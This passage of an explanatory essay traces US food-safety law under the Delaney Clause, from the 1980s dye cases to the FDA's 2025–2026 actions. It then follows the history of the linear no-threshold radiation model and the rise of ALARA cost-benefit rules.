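As many as 10,000 substances can pass into food in small amounts from packaging, machinery and cleaning products, according to Merrill. Many additives also contain impurities left over from manufacturing. As detection improved, chemists could expect to find carcinogens in more and more otherwise acceptable products.

In 1982 the FDA adopted what became known as the constituents policy. The agency reasoned that the clause bans an additive that causes cancer but does not require separate tests of each impurity. If the additive as a whole passed its animal tests, the clause did not apply, and the FDA could use a risk assessment to judge the impurity under the ordinary safety standard.

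The FDA applied the policy to Green No. 5, a dye for drugs and cosmetics that contained traces of a carcinogen called p-toluidine. Users would absorb at most about 50 billionths of a gram of p-toluidine a day, averaged over a lifetime. Two methods of calculation gave upper limits on the risk of one in 30 million and one in 300 million. Glenn Scott, who represented himself, sued on the ground that no level of a carcinogen was safe. In *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the FDA. It found the agency's reading reasonable and noted that Congress had mentioned impurities in the general safety rules for colours but not in the Delaney Clause.

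The policy fits the words of the statute better than their purpose. A dye can pass its animal tests because the impurity is harmless in such small amounts, or because a few hundred rodents are too few to reveal the harm. If Flemming was right that nobody could identify a safe dose, the small amount of the impurity should not have mattered.

### *Public Citizen v. Young*

The FDA went further on 7 August 1986, when it approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for external cosmetics. This time the dyes themselves had caused cancer in animals. The agency accepted the tests as state of the art and rejected the industry's attempts to explain the results away. It also admitted that a literal reading of the clause would forbid approval.

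The FDA argued that it could approve the dyes anyway because the risks were "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. The FDA claimed inherent authority to make a de minimis exception, under the old legal principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles, and proposed to ignore any lifetime risk below one in a million. It also argued that Congress had known of few carcinogens in 1958 and had not expected the clause to have much effect on the food supply.

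The table multiplies each risk by 240 million, roughly the population of the United States at the time, to estimate how many people would be affected. It assumes that everyone uses the product for life and faces the full estimated risk.

| Exposure | Estimated lifetime risk | Cases among 240 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion | 0.01 |
| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million | 27 |
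| p-toluidine in Green No. 5, higher estimate | 1 in 30 million | 8 |
| The FDA's proposed cut-off | 1 in 1 million | 240 |

The orange dye would probably cause no cases of cancer even if the whole country used it for a lifetime. The 27 cases from the red dye would be spread over some seventy years, or about one every two and a half years. One researcher told GAO that about one person in five dies of cancer, which would be 48 million of the same 240 million people.

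The Justice Department's 1988 Supreme Court brief in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* claimed that in all likelihood neither dye would ever give anyone cancer. For the red dye, the estimate alone doesn't support that claim without the government's other point, that the FDA had made a worst-case assumption at every stage, so the true number was probably far below 27.

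Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, did not dispute the risk figures but argued that they were irrelevant. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed, "with some reluctance". Judge Williams wrote that the risks were trivial. The riskier dye carried a lifetime risk of one in nine million. By the industry's figures, a person would run nine times that risk by eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural mould toxin every 250 days, or by spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger.

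He also accepted that the ban could make people less safe. For toxic dyes that did not cause cancer, the law allowed some risk. A manufacturer that could not use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might therefore switch to a toxic one with a risk of one in ten million.

The court nevertheless found that Congress had left no room for an exception. Judges normally presume that an agency may ignore trifles unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", and here the court thought that it had been. The neighbouring provision gave the FDA several factors to weigh for other hazards, but the law barred it from approving any dye that caused cancer in people or animals. In 1960 the House committee had rejected a proposal much like the FDA's new policy. Its members were alarmed about cancer, and several saw little value in artificial colours, which Delaney himself had said offered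 nothing but "eye appeal".

While the case was under way, the FDA added a second argument. It said that "induce cancer" was a legal term of art that did not cover a substance with only a trivial risk, even if it had caused cancer in laboratory animals. The judges thought this was the first argument in another form. High-dose tests had been standard in 1960, and Congress had known that the FDA would rely on animal tests. Because the judges considered Congress's intention clear, they did not defer to the agency's reading.

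After the ruling, the FDA could accept p-toluidine in Green No. 5 at an estimated risk of one in 30 million, but it could not accept Orange No. 17 at a risk more than 600 times smaller. This was because p-toluidine was an impurity in Green No. 5, while Orange No. 17 was itself the carcinogen. The Justice Department acknowledged that the decisions together produced anomalous results.

Williams pointed out that Congress had expected the FDA to come back and ask for a change if the scientific assumptions behind the clause proved wrong. "That moment may well have arrived," he wrote, "but we cannot provide the desired escape." He limited the ruling to colours and did not decide whether the clause for food additives was equally strict. The industry had warned that a strict reading would threaten foods containing vitamins C and D. He replied that the exemption for ingredients generally recognised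 as safe might protect them, and that Congress would surely act if it did not.

The cosmetics trade association asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. The government disagreed with part of the ruling but advised the justices not to take the case, partly because its own views on risk assessment were still developing and another agency was considering the same question for pesticides. The court declined to hear the case in 1988. The Justice Department had noted that the question might not return, because the Supreme Court often steps in when appeals courts disagree, but opponents of the FDA can always sue in Washington. The 1987 ruling gave them a strong reason to do so, and other appeals courts might never rule on the question.

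## The Delaney Clause from 1987 to 2026

The 1987 ruling left open whether the clause was equally strict for food additives. That question reached the courts through pesticides, because the law treated some pesticide residues as food additives. Congress exempted pesticides from the clause in 1996 but left it in place for everything else, and the FDA was still applying it in November 2026.

### Two standards for one crop

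The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets tolerances, the legal limits on pesticide residues in food. Under a 1954 law, it set tolerances for raw crops by weighing the risk to consumers against the need for an adequate and affordable food supply. The same limit applied to processed food unless processing concentrated the residue, as can happen when grapes become raisins. The residue then counted as a food additive, and the Delaney Clause applied.

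The National Research Council found little sign that Congress had intended this result. Many members considered pesticides necessary and additives optional, and they thought the pesticide question had been settled in 1954. Congress also added the clause to the 1958 bill late, which left little time to compare the two standards.

The EPA extended the clause's reach by policy. If the clause barred a pesticide from raisins, the agency also refused to allow it on fresh grapes. But it applied the clause mainly to new products. The National Research Council reported that by 1987 the EPA had used the clause to refuse pesticides that were only weakly carcinogenic, but had never used it to withdraw an existing tolerance, usually because it lacked acceptable data on the older products. Farmers kept using those products, some of which carried estimated cancer risks as high as one in 10,000. About 90%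 of the estimated cancer risk from pesticides in food came from tolerances granted before 1978.

The clause itself made no distinction between old and new pesticides. But strictly enforcing it against the old ones could also have backfired. Nine fungicides suspected of causing cancer made up about 90% of fungicide sales, and farmers could generally substitute one for another. If the EPA had banned them one at a time, farmers might have switched to something worse.

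The council estimated how much cancer risk four different policies would remove, using 28 pesticides for which it had risk figures.

| Policy | Estimated risk removed |
|---|---|
| No carcinogenic pesticides on any food | 100% |
| No carcinogenic pesticides in processed foods or on the crops they come from | 55% |
| Maximum risk of one in a million for each pesticide on each crop, counting raw and processed food | 98% |
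| Maximum risk of one in a million, counting processed food only | 35% |

The gap between 98% and 55%, which the council stressed, comes mostly from differences in which foods the policies covered. About 45% of the estimated risk came from foods that the EPA regarded as having no processed form, including meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables, and the clause did not apply to them. The gap does not show that tolerating a small risk is safer than tolerating none, because a zero-risk policy removes more risk when both policies cover the same foods. The case for the one-in-a-million limit was that it could remove 98% of the risk while cancelling only 32% of the tolerances. A complete ban would have cancelled them all, leaving some growers with no effective fungicide.

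These figures are rough because the council assumed that every crop carried the maximum legal residue and relied on EPA estimates of each pesticide's potency that had not gone through formal peer review. It also left out the benefits of pesticides, which the EPA would have had to consider in practice. The council expected the actual reductions to be smaller but thought the uniform limit would still do better than the existing approach.

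### *Les v. Reilly*

In October 1988 the EPA announced that it would allow carcinogenic pesticides in processed food if the risk was negligible. This was essentially the de minimis exception that a court had denied the FDA in 1987. The EPA applied it to pesticides including benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, which its existing rules allowed in foods such as raisins, tomato products, flour and mint oil. Opponents petitioned the agency in 1989 to revoke those rules, and sued when it refused.

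The Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) ended the exception. The EPA had argued that Congress was not thinking about pesticides when it passed the clause. The judges replied that Delaney was largely reacting to the FDA's decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. He had wanted the door to such decisions "slammed shut and locked". The court also noted that Congress had amended the relevant sections several times without loosening the clause, and took this as approval of the strict reading. The Supreme Court treated congressional inaction similarly in *Kimble* two decades later.

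Drawing on the council's report, the EPA made the more practical argument that a strict reading could ban a pesticide that concentrated in processed food while allowing a more dangerous one that did not. The judges did not dispute this, and they quoted Merrill's view that the clause was both unambiguous and unwise. They wrote that any change was "for Congress to direct."

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993, according to an EPA chronology (1994). The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* quoted an agency spokesman as saying of the four pesticides, "We don't have much option on that."

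### The bargain of 1996

The number of pesticide uses at risk was unclear. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, from the advocacy group Environmental Working Group, says that the clause prohibited only about 80 of 7,000 tolerances. But under the EPA's policy on raw crops, a farmer could lose the use of a pesticide on a whole crop because of a residue in one processed product. After the ruling, the EPA sought comments on a petition that called this policy illegal and unsound. The number of affected pesticides was also likely to grow as companies submitted modern tests on older products. FoodReview, a US Agriculture Department magazine, reported at least limited evidence that 66 or more of about 350 pesticides approved for food use caused cancer.

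Farmers and pesticide makers now needed Congress to act, which gave consumer and environmental groups bargaining power. An early industry bill would have replaced the clause with an undefined "negligible risk" standard and required the EPA to weigh health against economic benefits. A rival bill from Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman would have set a risk limit of one in a million for both raw and processed food.

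The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 combined relief for the industry with stricter safety rules. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, explains that Congress left the wording of the Delaney Clause unchanged but redefined "food additive" to exclude all pesticide residues. In return, the EPA had to find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for residues in both raw and processed food, which the committee report equated with a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million. The agency also had to consider combined exposures and normally add a tenfold safety margin for infants and children. A 1993 National Research Council report on children's diets had argued that existing limits did not properly account for children.

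The House passed the bill 417 to 0, and the Senate approved it by unanimous consent. Cross (1997) criticised the compromise in *The Consequences of Consensus* but agreed that its main purpose was to deal with the clause's effect on pesticides. The child-safety provisions allowed groups that had defended the clause to support removing it from pesticide law.

Food and Water, a campaign group in Vermont, complained that 35 pesticides about to be banned would stay in use. Some of the law's supporters disliked a provision that still let the EPA consider the benefits of certain carcinogens. The legal scholar Watnick later argued that the EPA was not strictly applying many of the protections for children. A flexible standard can cover more food than a ban, but it also requires the agency to make more decisions, which creates more chances for error.

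It also gives companies a reason to produce better evidence. Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* points out that scientists now had more incentive to find out whether a carcinogen has a harmless dose. Even with conclusive proof of a safe dose, the clause would have barred a carcinogenic pesticide that concentrated in processed food.

The same House committee drafted a second bill in 1996, H.R. 3200, but never voted on it. The bill would have replaced the clause with a negligible-risk standard for additives, colours and animal feed. Turner, who defends the clause, thinks the pesticide deal would be hard to repeat. In that deal, consumer groups gained a stricter standard for the many carcinogenic residues that the clause had never covered, and he sees no similar loophole for additives. He seems mostly right, although the exemption for ingredients generally recognised as safe might be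 one.

### Six flavourings and their natural twins

The clause still applied to additives such as the six synthetic flavourings that the FDA delisted in 2018, whose natural counterparts stayed legal. The FDA cited industry estimates of how much of each chemical Americans consume from each source, including these three:

| Chemical | Added as a flavouring each year | Naturally present in food each year |
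|---|---|---|
| Myrcene (citrus juice) | 860 kg | 14,177,215 kg |
| Pyridine (coffee) | 27 kg | 73,861 kg |
| Pulegone (mint) | 6 kg | 866 kg |

Banning the synthetic versions could therefore reduce total consumption of each chemical by less than 1%. If myrcene were dangerous at these levels, the FDA would also need to worry about orange juice, which contains it naturally.

The agency was less certain about a fourth flavouring, methyl eugenol, which is also found in basil. The body can convert small amounts of it into a substance that binds to DNA. Researchers had found traces of this binding in 150 of 151 human liver samples, though nearly all the donors had cancer or chronic liver disease. The FDA said the science was not good enough to calculate the risk to people. It still thought harm unlikely, partly because the dose estimated to cause tumours in about 10% of test animals was about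 64,000 times what people consumed, relative to body weight.

The 1958 argument that nobody can identify a safe dose of a carcinogen is still somewhat persuasive for this chemical. It also applies to basil, although the FDA noted that another compound in basil had reduced the DNA binding in rats. That finding might justify treating the whole herb differently from the pure chemical, but not treating natural and synthetic flavourings differently in general.

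### Red No. 3

Red No. 3, also called erythrosine, gives sweets, icing and some medicines a cherry-red colour. In two lifetime feeding studies published in 1987, male rats fed diets containing up to 4% Red No. 3 developed thyroid tumours. Other tests found no cancer in mice, gerbils, dogs or female rats.

FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025) describes how the tumours probably arise. The dye raises the level of a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, which makes the gland's cells multiply, and some of the growths can become tumours. Rodents are much more sensitive than people to this kind of hormonal change, and human studies have not shown that the dye consistently alters thyroid hormones. The agency concluded that the rat tumours were of "limited relevance to humans". In its public announcement, the FDA (2025) said more firmly that the way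 the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in people, although it acknowledges in the formal order that scientists have not established the exact mechanism even in rats.

In its order, the FDA estimates that people consume at most 0.25 milligrams of the dye per kilogram of body weight a day. The highest dose that did not cause the relevant hormonal effects in rats was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day. The FDA calls this a 210-fold margin, but its two figures give a ratio of about 143. Either way, the agency found that the dye met the ordinary standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm.

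The FDA nevertheless revoked the dye's approval for food and swallowed medicines in January 2025. Manufacturers had asked it to consider the newer evidence about how the tumours form, but the FDA replied that the clause left it no discretion once the dye had caused cancer in an animal. It also refused to convene an advisory committee, because nobody seriously disputed the rat results and there was no scientific judgement left to make.

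The FDA had accepted those results in 1990, when it stopped allowing Red No. 3 in cosmetics and medicines applied to the skin. The dye remained legal in food for another 35 years because the FDA had listed the uses differently. The cosmetic approval was provisional and ended when the agency declined to extend it. The food approval had been permanent since 1969, so it lasted until the agency separately revoked it.

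Consumer groups petitioned for that decision in 2022. In October 2023, California banned the dye from food, effective January 2027, and other states proposed bans. *Citing No Risk to Humans, FDA Revokes Authorization of Color Additive* (2025), by the law firm Haynes Boone, also mentions widespread criticism of the FDA's slowness. The federal order gives food manufacturers until 15 January 2027 and drug manufacturers until 18 January 2028 to stop using the dye. Products made with it before those dates can remain on sale.

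### The position in December 2026

The clause still covers food additives, colours and animal drugs. The FDA most recently used it on 9 November 2026, when it revoked approval for methylene chloride, a solvent, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables. National Law Review's *FDA Revokes Authorizations of Substances for Use in Color Additive Production* (2026) reports that the petitioners also wanted the FDA to apply the clause to methylene chloride and two other solvents used to extract colours from annatto, paprika and turmeric. The agency refused because any residue would be an impurity in the colour and not the colour itself, a distinction it had won in *Scott* in 1984.

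The FDA withdrew the extraction approvals anyway, because manufacturers had stopped using them. According to FoodIngredientsFirst's *US FDA revokes authorizations for solvent uses in natural food color manufacturing*, all the changes take effect on 11 January 2027. The colour manufacturers' association had asked the agency to remove the ink approval as well, so the clause probably cost the industry little in this case.

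BHA, a preservative that keeps fats from going rancid, could be a harder case. It causes tumours in the forestomach of rodents, an organ people do not have. The US National Toxicology Program has listed it as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in humans since 1991, and the FDA opened a new review in February 2026. FDA regulations list BHA both as an approved additive and as an ingredient generally recognised as safe. A finding that it causes cancer in animals would end its approval as an additive, but the clause does not cover ingredients generally recognised as safe. For those uses, the FDA would have to decide whether experts still regard BHA as safe.

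The FDA has also proposed two broader changes. *Trump officials propose new scrutiny of food additives and ingredients* (Scripps News, 2026) describes an August plan to require manufacturers to notify regulators before introducing new ingredients. *FDA proposes allowing some chemicals into food without safety review* (Main Street Independent, 2026) reports that in October the agency proposed extending the "threshold of regulation" exemption to chemicals added directly to food. The exemption currently covers substances that reach food in tiny amounts from packaging or equipment, and it excludes known carcinogens.

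Neither proposal could repeal the clause. Even a food bill such as the proposed FRESH Act would free the FDA from the clause only if it changed the clause or exempted more substances, as the 1996 Act did for pesticides.

### Does the clause misdirect the FDA?

In *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause*, Samuels argues that Congress should change the law so that the FDA can judge additives by modern toxicology. She also thinks the clause undermines trust in the agency, which has to ban substances while insisting that they are safe. The decision on pulegone, a flavouring of which six kilograms are used a year, supports her point about priorities. FDA scientists had to assess the cancer evidence, and their conclusion that pulegone was safe made no difference to the outcome. Nobody seems to have measured how much such work the clause causes, or what the staff would otherwise have done.

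Supporters see the clause as a way to make a slow agency act. The petitioners against the flavourings went to a federal appeals court in 2018 to press for a decision, and the clause barred the FDA from rejecting their petition on the grounds that the risk was small. The Red No. 3 order also partly answered a petition one of the groups had filed in 2008. Under the ordinary safety standard, the FDA would presumably have kept both the dye and the flavourings.

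However, despite the clause, the FDA allowed Red No. 3 in food for 35 years after it accepted the rat studies. It acted only after outside groups filed a petition, and pressure from the states may have mattered as much as the law. The FDA can also remove old additives without the clause. In 2024 it banned brominated vegetable oil, used in some soft drinks, under the ordinary safety standard after studies found possible harm to the thyroid. California had already banned both additives.

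The clause also singles out additives that cause cancer in animals, which is a poor way to find the neglected additives that matter most. It does not apply to additives that might harm the heart or affect children's behaviour unless they also cause cancer. If the FDA is right about Red No. 3, the federal ban will prevent no cancers, and manufacturers will have to replace a dye that California's ban would have kept out of food sold there anyway.

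## How radiation protection came to assume no safe dose, 1927 to 1991

During the 1950s many radiation experts, like the supporters of the Delaney Clause, came to doubt that any dose was safe. But regulators could not ban radiation, because everyone receives some from rocks, air and space, and doctors need X-rays. Instead they set limits and told users to keep doses as far below those limits as was reasonable. They relied on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no dose free of risk.

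### Measuring dose and harm

Radiation harms the body by depositing energy in its tissues, and some types do more damage than others for the same amount of energy. In 1960, neutrons were by convention counted as ten times as harmful as gamma rays, according to *Background material for the development of radiation protection standards* (1960), a report of the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the US president. The rem and the sievert are units of dose that adjust for this difference. One sievert equals 100 rem, so one millisievert (mSv) equals 100 millirem (mrem). An average American receives about 3 mSv a year from natural sources.

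High doses of radiation cause injuries that occur only above a threshold and get worse as the dose increases. According to the Federal Radiation Council, a person who receives less than 25 rem at once has no detectable symptoms. At 100 to 200 rem people feel sick and tired, and about 450 rem may kill half of those exposed.

A larger dose of radiation makes cancer more likely but not more severe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and the use of radioactive materials, calls such effects stochastic, meaning that they occur by chance. Scientists still disagree about whether these effects also have a threshold.

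### The tolerance dose

The first harms people learned about were injuries. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) describes an experimenter who lost a patch of hair within three months of the discovery of X-rays, after using them to try to detect a coin through his head. A German memorial list of people who died from their work with radiation eventually reached 360 names.

By the 1930s experts thought they could protect workers by keeping them below a "tolerance dose", an amount of radiation the body could take without harm. One early proposal was a hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin, spread over a month. According to *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the main international advisory body, chose a limit of 0.2 roentgens a day in 1934, and its American counterpart, now called the NCRP, chose 0.1 in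 1936. A roentgen of X-rays is roughly one rem, so the American limit allowed about 25 rem over 250 working days, five times the present annual limit for US workers.

Research in genetics had already given reason to doubt that a tolerance dose, which made sense for burns and anaemia, covered every kind of harm. In 1927 Hermann Muller, a zoologist at the University of Texas, showed that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. According to Doll, the number of mutations rose roughly in proportion to the dose.

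One of Muller's students, S. P. Ray-Chaudhuri, later tested whether flies could tolerate radiation delivered slowly. Raman and Jha (2026), in *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*, report that his lowest total dose was 400 roentgens and his lowest rate was 0.01 roentgens a minute, at which 400 roentgens takes about four weeks. The number of mutations depended on the total dose and not on how fast the flies received it. This was good evidence that flies did not recover between small exposures. But he had not tested small total doses, since 400 roentgens at once might kill a person.

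By mid-century specialists accepted that any dose could cause mutations, but most did not think that mutations caused cancer. They expected to prevent cancer by avoiding visible damage to tissue. There was one warning sign, a 1944 study in which leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of deaths among American radiologists, against 0.44% among other doctors. The radiologists' figure was based on only 173 deaths, about eight of them from leukaemia, but the difference was too large to put down to chance.

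### From mutations to cancer

The NCRP replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose" in 1954. The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) explains that the new term implied an acceptable risk at low doses, whereas the old one had implied no harm. NCRP's *Permissible Dose from External Sources of Ionizing Radiation* reports that the committee had also decided, at a meeting in 1948, to lower the limit of 0.1 roentgens a day.

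Also in 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout around the world. Governments now wanted to know what very small doses would do to whole populations. The US National Academy of Sciences set up several committees, including a genetics panel on which Muller served.

The panel reported in June 1956 that any dose could cause mutations, that nearly all detectable mutations were harmful, and that the harm was proportional to the total dose a person received before having children. It recommended that the average American receive no more than 10 roentgens of man-made radiation to the reproductive organs by age 30. The panel acknowledged that its numbers were weak because it had to apply results from flies and mice to people. It estimated that a dose somewhere between 5 and 150 roentgens would double the natural mutation rate.

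Evidence about people came mainly from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *William Jackson Schull and mutation studies on human cohorts* quotes a researcher there who recalled that scientists assumed people would follow the same straight line as flies, corn and wasps. His group examined children born in the two cities from 1948 to 1954 and found only a suggestive change in the ratio of boys to girls. By 1952, however, surveys had shown conclusively that the bombs' radiation raised the risk of leukaemia. Researchers then began the Life Span Study, which has followed about 120,000 residents of the two cities and is still the main source of evidence on the long-term effects of radiation.

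In 1956 the main reason for worrying about small doses was inherited damage. Experiments on mice leave little doubt that radiation can cause such damage, but studies of people have still not demonstrated it. Cancer later became the main concern, and regulators kept the straight-line relation between dose and harm from genetics before they had good evidence that it applied to cancer at low doses.

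Scientists were divided about this step. In 1958 a United Nations committee thought the leukaemia data fitted a threshold and a straight line equally well. A National Academy of Sciences committee objected a year later that "a considerable body of experimental evidence" favoured a curve, and so presumably a threshold. The Federal Radiation Council treated the straight line as an upper limit on the risk. An NCRP committee concluded after a year's study that nobody could prove any relationship at low doses, but that assuming a straight line would be prudent.

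The ICRP took much the same position in 1965. It conceded that the assumption might be wrong, but it saw "no practical alternative" and thought the assumption was unlikely to underestimate the risk. The model thus began as a cautious working rule, but some later users treated it as established fact. In 1972 a new National Academy committee used a straight line to estimate cancer deaths at low doses. Its successor split in 1980. Most members preferred a curve that gave lower risks at small doses, one wanted a straight line, and another a steeper curve with no straight part. The next general report, in 1990, returned to the linear model and put the risk of solid tumours about three times higher than before.

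### The charge against the 1956 panel

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, argues that LNT originated in scientific misconduct. In *LNTgate* (2017), he focuses on the panel's published summary, which said that six of its geneticists had estimated the damage to the US population. He found that nine had. By his account, James Crow, the member who collated the estimates, left out the three lowest, and the panel then reported the uncertainty among the other six as 100-fold when it was 750-fold. Crow had warned the chairman in a letter that readers would have no confidence in such wide limits. In *Muller's nobel prize research and peer review*, Calabrese also accuses Muller of misinterpreting his own results.

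Beyea reviewed the same history in *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*. He found that the genetic evidence of the 1950s overwhelmingly favoured a straight line, that the panel had not suppressed any calculations, and that Calabrese had neglected the statistics. The few studies that departed from the line more often suggested greater harm at low doses than smaller harm. Calabrese replied with what he called newly uncovered evidence and repeated his call for an inquiry into the panel.

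Calabrese also criticizes Ray-Chaudhuri's fly experiment for poor temperature control and a change of strain halfway through. Raman and Jha answer that Ray-Chaudhuri ran the experiment eight times with consistent results and discussed its limitations himself. Their further accusation that Calabrese had a "sinister design" is as hard to establish as his claims about the motives of dead geneticists.

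Crow's later recollections suggest a more ordinary reason for the large differences between estimates, which is that the panel members may have been counting different things. *Of Epistemes and Insects* cites his 1987 account, in which the panel disagreed mainly about how to measure harm. Muller wanted to count every mutation that would reduce a descendant's chance of surviving and reproducing, however far in the future, but many colleagues thought this a misleading measure of human welfare.

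If Calabrese is right about the three missing estimates, the panel made the risk look larger and more certain than its members believed, which would be a serious fault. But the estimates were of how much damage a given dose would do, and even a 750-fold disagreement about that is not evidence that small doses do no damage.

It would also settle little about the present rules. In *Response to Calabrese and Selby*, a letter from about forty radiation scientists, Little, Ainsbury and colleagues argue that LNT rests mainly on studies of cancer in people, including bomb survivors with low doses and, more recently, nuclear workers. They trace the model to the ICRP's statements of the 1960s. This probably understates the influence of genetics, since Muller's work had persuaded experts that they could not assume a threshold. The 1956 panel was also not the only source, since the NCRP had already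 accepted the no-threshold model as its guiding philosophy in 1954, according to *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*.

### The formula

LNT needs only one line of arithmetic:

excess risk = risk coefficient × dose

A common round figure for the coefficient is 5% per sievert, meaning that a dose of one sievert, spread over time, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. One millisievert, a thousandth of a sievert, adds 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. That would raise an American's chance of dying of cancer from about 20% to 20.005%.

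| Dose | In mSv | In rem | Added risk of fatal cancer under LNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limit for a member of the public, one year | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Natural background in the US, one year | about 3 | about 0.3 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| US limit for a radiation worker, one year | 50 | 5 | 1 in 400 |

Nobody can check the first of these risks directly. Even if researchers knew the normal cancer death rate exactly, they would need about 250 million people who had each received one extra millisievert to tell an excess of 1 in 20,000 from chance by the usual statistical standard. They would also have to follow those people until all of them had died. At 100 mSv they would need only about 25,000 people. Estimates for very small doses therefore depend on the assumed shape of the dose-response curve, as they did for saccharin.

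### Adding up tiny doses

Collective dose is the sum of the doses that everyone in a group receives, measured in person-sieverts or person-rem. It is 1,000 person-sieverts whether 10,000 people receive 100 mSv each or 100 million people receive 0.01 mSv each. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, LNT predicts 50 deaths in both cases.

The 1956 panel had used this kind of reasoning before the term was common. It compared 10,000 people who received 200 roentgens each with the whole US population receiving one roentgen each. The first group might have about 100 seriously handicapped children as a result, which a study could detect. The US population might have several thousand, but they would be undetectable among 100 million births. The panel thought it wrong to disregard the larger harm just because it was harder to detect.

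The best argument for collective dose is that if risk is proportional to dose, spreading the same radiation over more people doesn't reduce the number of deaths. A regulator who ignored tiny individual doses would let a polluter comply by building a taller chimney to disperse the radiation.

But the result depends entirely on the part of the curve that nobody has measured. If there were a threshold at 1 mSv, the 50 deaths among 100 million people would fall to zero, while the 50 in the more heavily exposed group would hardly change. Even without a threshold, each person in the larger group faces a risk of only 1 in 2 million, which most people would not bother to avoid. The Institute of Medicine describes growing concern by 1980 about calculating hypothetical cancers at doses far below those known to cause harm. The ICRP itself has since advised against predicting deaths by adding up trivial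 doses across large populations.

Collective dose is easier to defend as a way to compare options. An engineer choosing between two repair plans for the same fifty workers can reasonably prefer the one with the lower total dose without claiming to know how many cancers it would prevent.

### How ALARA became law

If every dose carries some risk, a legal limit cannot mark the point where radiation becomes safe. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, a worker who received the full 50 mSv every year for forty years would accumulate two sieverts and an added 10% chance of dying of cancer. Few workers receive anywhere near that much, but the example shows why regulators who accepted the model wanted more than a limit. In the model, cutting a dose from 20 mSv to 10 reduces risk as much as cutting it from 50 to 40. Eliminating all exposure would mean closing reactors and X-ray departments, so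 regulators have to decide when a further reduction is no longer worth its cost.

ALARA, the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below the legal limits, follows from this reasoning. The Federal Radiation Council came close to this requirement in 1960, when it urged users to keep doses "as far below this guide as practicable". The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, added a similar phrase to its rules in the early 1970s. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) dates the addition to 1971, while the Institute of Medicine dates it to 1972. In 1975 the NRC adopted numerical guides for routine releases from power reactors.

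The NRC's 1991 revision of its radiation rules, known as Part 20, turned ALARA from advice into a general duty for the organisations it licenses. The rules set an annual limit of 5 rem (50 mSv) for workers and lowered the limit for members of the public from 500 mrem to 100 mrem (1 mSv). They also adopted "effective dose", which combines radiation from outside the body with radiation from material a person has breathed in or swallowed. Because effective dose adds the risks to different organs, it too relies on LNT.

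ALARA is a risk-based rule and in principle much more flexible than the Delaney Clause. The legal definition requires licensees to consider the state of technology, the cost of improvements compared with their benefits, and the public interest in using nuclear energy. A licensee does not have to spend large sums to remove a trivial dose. But neither the definition nor the duty includes a de minimis exception or sets a threshold above which spending is excessive.

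### The price of a person-rem

Comparing costs with benefits requires putting a dollar value on avoided radiation. The question of what value to use came up at a 1974 hearing on reactor releases. According to the NRC, published estimates ranged from $10 to $980 per person-rem, and the commission found no consensus on the right figure. In 1975 it adopted $1,000 as an interim value.

Since 1995 the agency has calculated the value for its own cost-benefit analyses by multiplying the risk from one rem by the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $900 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

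| Year | Value of a statistical life | Risk per person-rem | Value per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $3 million | 0.00073 | $2,000 (rounded) |
| 2022 | $9 million, in 2014 dollars | 0.00058 | $5,200 (rounded) |

Suppose a reactor operator could install shielding for $200,000 that would spare its workers 20 person-rem over the years. At $5,200 per person-rem, the benefit is $104,000, so the shielding is not worth buying. If it would spare them 50 person-rem, the benefit is $260,000 and the operator should install it.

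The same figure, $5,200 per person-rem, implies a price for preventing a death. A coefficient of 5% per sievert is 0.05% per rem, or one death for every 2,000 person-rem, so preventing that death is worth 2,000 × $5,200, or about $10 million. The NRC's slightly higher risk estimate gives $9 million, the value of a statistical life that the agency started with. Someone who thinks LNT exaggerates the risk at low doses would put the true cost of each death averted much higher, and perhaps at infinity if there is a threshold.

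The interim $1,000 figure is still in the 1975 regulation. Applicants must use it when designing radioactive waste systems unless they can justify a lower one, even though the NRC uses $5,200 elsewhere. Inflation has made the $1,000 worth far less than when the commission chose it, so this part of the rule has gradually become more lenient.

### Why "reasonably" had no fixed stopping point

The 1975 regulation does set a point at which plants can stop reducing routine releases from reactors. Once the annual dose is down to 3 mrem from liquids and 5 mrem from gases, a plant need not add equipment that costs more than $1,000 for each person-rem it prevents among people living within 50 miles.

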